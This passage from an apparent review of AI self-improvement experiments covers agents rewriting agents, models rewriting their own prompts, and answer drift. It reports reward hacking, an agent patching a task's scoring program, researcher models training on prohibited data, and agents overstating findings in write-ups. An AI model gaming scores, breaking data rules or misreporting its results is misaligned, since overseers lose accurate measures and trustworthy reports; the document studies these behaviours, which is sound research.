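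| Stroganov | The model's own prompt | Up to 20 versions, and 101 in one run | The model itself |
| Sahoo and colleagues | The model's answer to a task | Up to 20 rounds | Quality of the answer |

### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

AIDE² uses two agents. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model or designing an algorithm. The outer agent reads the inner agent's code and earlier results, then proposes a rewrite. The system runs the rewritten agent on every task and keeps it if its average score on hidden data beats the best so far. Every version gets the same budget in dollars, so it can score higher only by using that budget better.

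In 8 days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by an agent that engineers at Weco AI had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

The number of accepted rewrites is weak evidence of sustained improvement. Suppose the original agent and all 99 rewrites were equally good, and only luck separated their grades. Rewrite number $n$ would then have a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of accepted rewrites would be

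$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{100}\approx 4.2$$

The three runs averaged 4.3. (Some proposals had bugs and received no grade, which would lower the number expected from luck a little.)

Better evidence that the agent really improved comes from four benchmarks that were not used in the selection, covering programming contests, machine-learning competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The versions accepted at steps 47 and 85 both beat the original agent on all four, and the later one matched or beat the engineers' agent on all four. But the later version had the best score on only two benchmarks and the version from step 47 had the best on the other two, so the second half of the run did not make the agent better at everything.

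In the weather task, both improved versions made essentially the same changes to the forecasting program in every run. The original agent and the engineers' agent each found a comparable solution at most once. This is a small example of convergence in what agents produce, but offers little support for Yampolskiy's conjecture, because one version descends from the other and both use the same model.

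The final agent's own code doesn't look like the shortest possible program either. Some of its changes clearly help, such as giving the model a short summary of past work instead of the full history, which made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks. But the code also contains a rule for ignoring lucky scores, and that rule never changed which solution the agent chose. Srikanth and colleagues can't tell which parts produce the gains and which are leftovers. The acceptance test did little to reward removing code that did nothing.

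The final agent also patches one task's scoring program so that a single failed case no longer causes every case to fail. The patch was helpful, but an agent that can repair its scoring program might also be able to corrupt it. On a separate set of tasks, the agents' rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, or from about 21 of 38 cases to 12. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

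### Whether a better agent is a better improver

The inner agent improved, but the engineers' outer agent proposed every rewrite. The run therefore doesn't show whether the inner agent also got better at improving agents, which strict recursive self-improvement requires.

Srikanth and colleagues tested this by putting the version from step 47 in charge of proposing rewrites. They ran it three times for 50 steps and compared it with three runs led by the engineers' agent. All six runs started with the same inner agent to improve. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. The improved agent's runs came close to their final level after about 20 steps, and the others after about 40. With only three runs on each side, the result was inconclusive, and more would have been too expensive.

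The first run had continued from the same version and reached 0.778, so all these figures are close together. Scaffolds for this model may level off near 0.78 on these tasks, but the similarity could also be a coincidence, since individual runs varied considerably and nobody ran them for longer.

Noise in the grades can also make a system like this stop early. If a rewrite gets a lucky grade, the system accepts it, and every later rewrite has to beat that grade. Suppose the current agent's true score is 0.77 but it got 0.80 by luck. The system would then usually reject a successor with a true score of 0.79, and it might stop accepting changes even though better programs were available.

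### Most of the gain comes first

Xiao and colleagues tested five AI models as researchers, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Each had up to 24 hours and four GPUs (processors used for AI) to improve a model with 9 billion weights and a minimal scaffold. Each made three attempts at each of five kinds of task, for a total of 75 runs. Astra did best, raising the average test score from about 1% to 31%. A reference system, which combined a professionally trained version of the same model with a better scaffold, scored 37%.

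Of the runs that passed a check for rule violations, 28 improved on the starting system. The first gain was the largest in 25 of them, and the first version that the researcher model tested typically produced about three quarters of the total gain.

Gains also became rarer as runs went on. For runs with at least five tested versions, Xiao and colleagues divided the work after the first version into two halves. The share of versions that set a new best fell by more than half from the first half to the second. Some decline is normal, since new records get rarer even among random numbers. To allow for this, they compared each run with copies in which the order of the versions was shuffled. New bests were more common than in the shuffled runs during the first half, but not during the second.

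The starting point probably explains part of this pattern. A system that scores 1% may be failing because it can't follow the required format, in which case one repair can raise its score enormously. A system that started at 30% wouldn't have such an easy gain. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' data on programming sessions raised a similar doubt, since people also tend to make their largest changes first.

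Improvements also interfered with each other. In one of Astra's runs, Xiao and colleagues compared trained and untrained versions of the small model on the same 51 tasks:

| Scaffold | Untrained model | Model after first training | Model after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 30 | 35 | not tested |
| Revised version | 38 | 34 | 42 |

At first, training helped the model solve five more tasks. After Astra improved the scaffold, the trained model did worse than the untrained one because it had learned habits that suited the old scaffold. Retraining restored the benefit. A change that passes an acceptance test can therefore make the system worse after a later change, so a system may have to revisit old decisions as it improves.

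In the same run, the final version solved 42 of the 51 tasks that Astra used to compare candidates, but only 22 of 51 test tasks. A system that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score selects partly for luck, so that score can overstate its progress. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat only the test score as a measure of real ability.

In 22 of the 75 runs, the researcher model used data the rules prohibited, and in six of those it also trained the small model on that data. Astra never used prohibited data, and three other models accounted for 20 of the 22 cases. A system can therefore raise its score on a fixed test in ways its designers didn't intend.

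### An attempt to invent something new

Most of these gains came from adjusting known techniques. To keep improving after those run out, an AI would need to find new ones. The research group Epoch AI tested this by asking AI agents to invent a training method that worked as well as one humans had recently developed, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method.

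Owen and Bye report that the AI agents' best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, and their write-ups overstated their findings. The result comes from one method and an early version of the test, so the figure may not apply to other inventions.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness. Two agents dropped their most ambitious research targets within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach afterwards. When criticised, they mostly added caveats to their existing findings. The performance of an agent like this could level off well before its hardware limits it, because the agent keeps refining one idea.

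### Six models rewriting their own prompts

Stroganov gave six models tools for rewriting their own prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt. It drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted or rejected the draft. The run ended when the model declared that it was finished, or after 20 versions.

In each run, the model received one of three instructions. The first set no goal, the second was to make itself happier, and the third was to make itself better, by its own definition of "better". Each model had three runs with each instruction, for a total of 54 runs. The table gives the number of runs in which the model declared itself finished.

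| Model | No goal | Happier | Better | Average last version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 18.0 |

Both Claude models finished in every run, at version 10 at the latest. GPT-4o finished in one of nine runs, or 11%. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit to see whether it would stop later, and at version 101 it still had not. (The table counts that run as 20 versions.)

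The models that kept going did so in different ways. GPT-4o's prompts stayed at about 200 to 300 words in the long run, but when it tried to become better, about 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. When asked to become better, Grok-4 tended to add items to a list. One new version differed from the last only by the phrase "health literacy", which Grok-4 described as "a genuine step forward".

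When asked to become happier, Gemini 3 Pro invented a series of characters and criticised each one before replacing it. In one run it was the Gardener in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, and the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19. This resembles the cycle that a finite machine must eventually enter, except that the wording changed each time.

A strict acceptance test does not seem to explain why the Claude models stopped. Claude Opus rejected 72% of its own drafts and GPT-4o rejected 4%, but Gemini rejected 44% and finished in only two of its nine runs, while Grok-4 rejected 18% and finished in six. The instruction also mattered. Models finished in 15 of 18 runs without a goal, but in only seven of 18 when asked to become better. To predict whether a run would stop, an observer would need to know both the model and its instructions.

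### Whether the new versions were better

To find out whether the rewrites in the "better" runs were improvements, Stroganov ran a blind audit of five of the models (Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available). He took questions that each model had used to test its prompts and generated new answers with the old prompt and with the new one. The same model then chose the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the result counted only if it chose the same answer both times.

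For changes made after the first version, the results were:

| Model | New version better | Old version better | Choice changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 19 |

GPT-5.1 chose answers from its old prompt twice as often as answers from its new one. Its prompts had grown from about 800 words to 2,400, and it often chose the shorter answers that the earlier prompt produced. So it had adopted changes that it would have rejected in a blind comparison. Even the first rewrite was a doubtful improvement. Across all five models, the rewritten prompt beat no prompt in only nine of 16 comparisons and lost in five.

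Stroganov concludes that GPT-4o's changes made no detectable difference. That may be right, but the result also suggests that GPT-4o was a poor judge. A judge that guessed at random would choose the same answer twice about half the time, but GPT-4o chose based on position in all 19 comparisons. It may do this only when two answers are almost equally good, or its position bias may be strong enough to hide real differences. An independent judge could help show which explanation is correct.

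The audit gives almost no information about whether the Claude models stopped at the right time, because they made so few changes after the first version that there are only six comparisons. The new prompt won two, the old one won two, and two were undecided. The models may have reached the best prompt they could write, or they may have missed improvements that a longer search would have found.

Stroganov searched 631 notes in which the models explained their decisions and found no mention that a difference between two versions in the models' own tests might be due to chance.

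### What happened to the stated values

Stroganov also tracked the values the models wrote into their prompts. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most of each model's runs, starting with the first version. He searched 134 prompts from the runs without a goal for phrases such as "acquire resources", "resist shutdown" and "power-seek", and found none. This is only weak evidence against Omohundro's prediction about resources, since a model that can only edit its instructions has no resources to acquire.

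Individual values came and went more than this suggests. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one of four core groups of words (for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) disappeared between one version and the next. The Claude models mostly lost such words by shortening their prompts. One run by Claude Sonnet ended with the eight words "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together.", which mention neither helpfulness nor uncertainty. GPT-4o and Gemini kept adding and removing value words at a fairly constant rate.

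A word missing from a prompt doesn't mean the model has lost that value, because its weights haven't changed. Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without giving them a self-written prompt. Each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, but only slightly. The values therefore seem to come mainly from training. A model can also write a prompt praising honesty and still behave dishonestly, and the study did not test for this.

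### Drift in the answers

Sahoo and colleagues measured changes in a model's output rather than in its instructions. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful answering. After each answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to 20 rounds.

The Goal Drift Index compares the latest answer with the first. Differences in meaning make up 38% of the index, changes in the overall distribution of answers 29%, format 21% and vocabulary 12%. The average was 0.32 for coding, 0.33 for mathematics and 0.35 for truthfulness, all below the warning level of 0.44. The index rose at first, then stayed roughly steady after three to five rounds.

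Despite its name, the index does not measure goals. If a model corrects its answer to 7 × 8 from 54 to 56, the index rises although the model's goal is the same. A model with a new goal could also give the same answers as before and score zero. The averages are low partly because the program stopped working on a task once the index passed the warning level.

The answers could get worse in important ways even where the index stayed low. On the truthfulness tasks, the model broke the rules 170 times, including 91 cases in which it made something up. The index was also still trending upwards on 68 of the 189 tasks. The experiment doesn't show whether quality levelled off, because Sahoo and colleagues give two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which it did.

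### From short runs to unlimited time

A limit on the number of versions makes it hard to tell whether a system would have stopped later or never stopped. One of Grok-4's runs finished at version 20, the last one allowed, so it would have counted as unfinished under a limit of 19. Grok-4's three attempts to become better ended at versions 18 and 19 because the text had grown too long for the service to handle. Of Stroganov's 54 runs, 23 ended without a declaration, and any of them might have stopped soon afterwards or continued for thousands of versions.

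A model that declares itself finished hasn't permanently stopped either. The run ends because the program stops querying the model, which could still write a new prompt if queried again. The models also choose their words partly at random. If a model that declared itself finished had a 1% chance of making a change at each daily query, it would make one after about 100 days on average. To stop forever, the system would have to lose the ability to change, or the chance of a change would have to shrink quickly enough.

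The ceiling theorem guarantees that gains on a bounded score shrink if the system never accepts a lower score. Experiments can add only how soon the gains level off and at what score. In Xiao and colleagues' runs, most of the gain came within a day. But that score depends on the models and the budget, both of which keep changing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report METR's finding that public models are rapidly getting better at AI research and that their abilities are becoming harder to measure.

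A system that could train its own successor might therefore improve past the point where a fixed model gets stuck. The Decoder reports a step in this direction, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model from a fairly vague instruction. It also reports that Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its successor without human help. Such a system would still have a limit on a sealed machine, but experiments with fixed models don't show where that limit is.

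The evidence on values is the hardest to extend to a self-improving general AI. In Stroganov's study, the weights stayed the same, so a model that deleted every value from its prompt would go back to its trained behaviour. A system that retrained itself would not have that fallback. Pu and colleagues find that studies of systems that revise and reuse their improvement methods focus more on ability than on whether constraints still hold.

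A short run in which a system never loses its goal could not rule out a small, constant risk that eventually destroys that goal. If each rewrite had a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanently removing the goal, it would survive 100 rewrites about 90% of the time, so an experiment as long as GPT-4o's longest run would probably show no loss.
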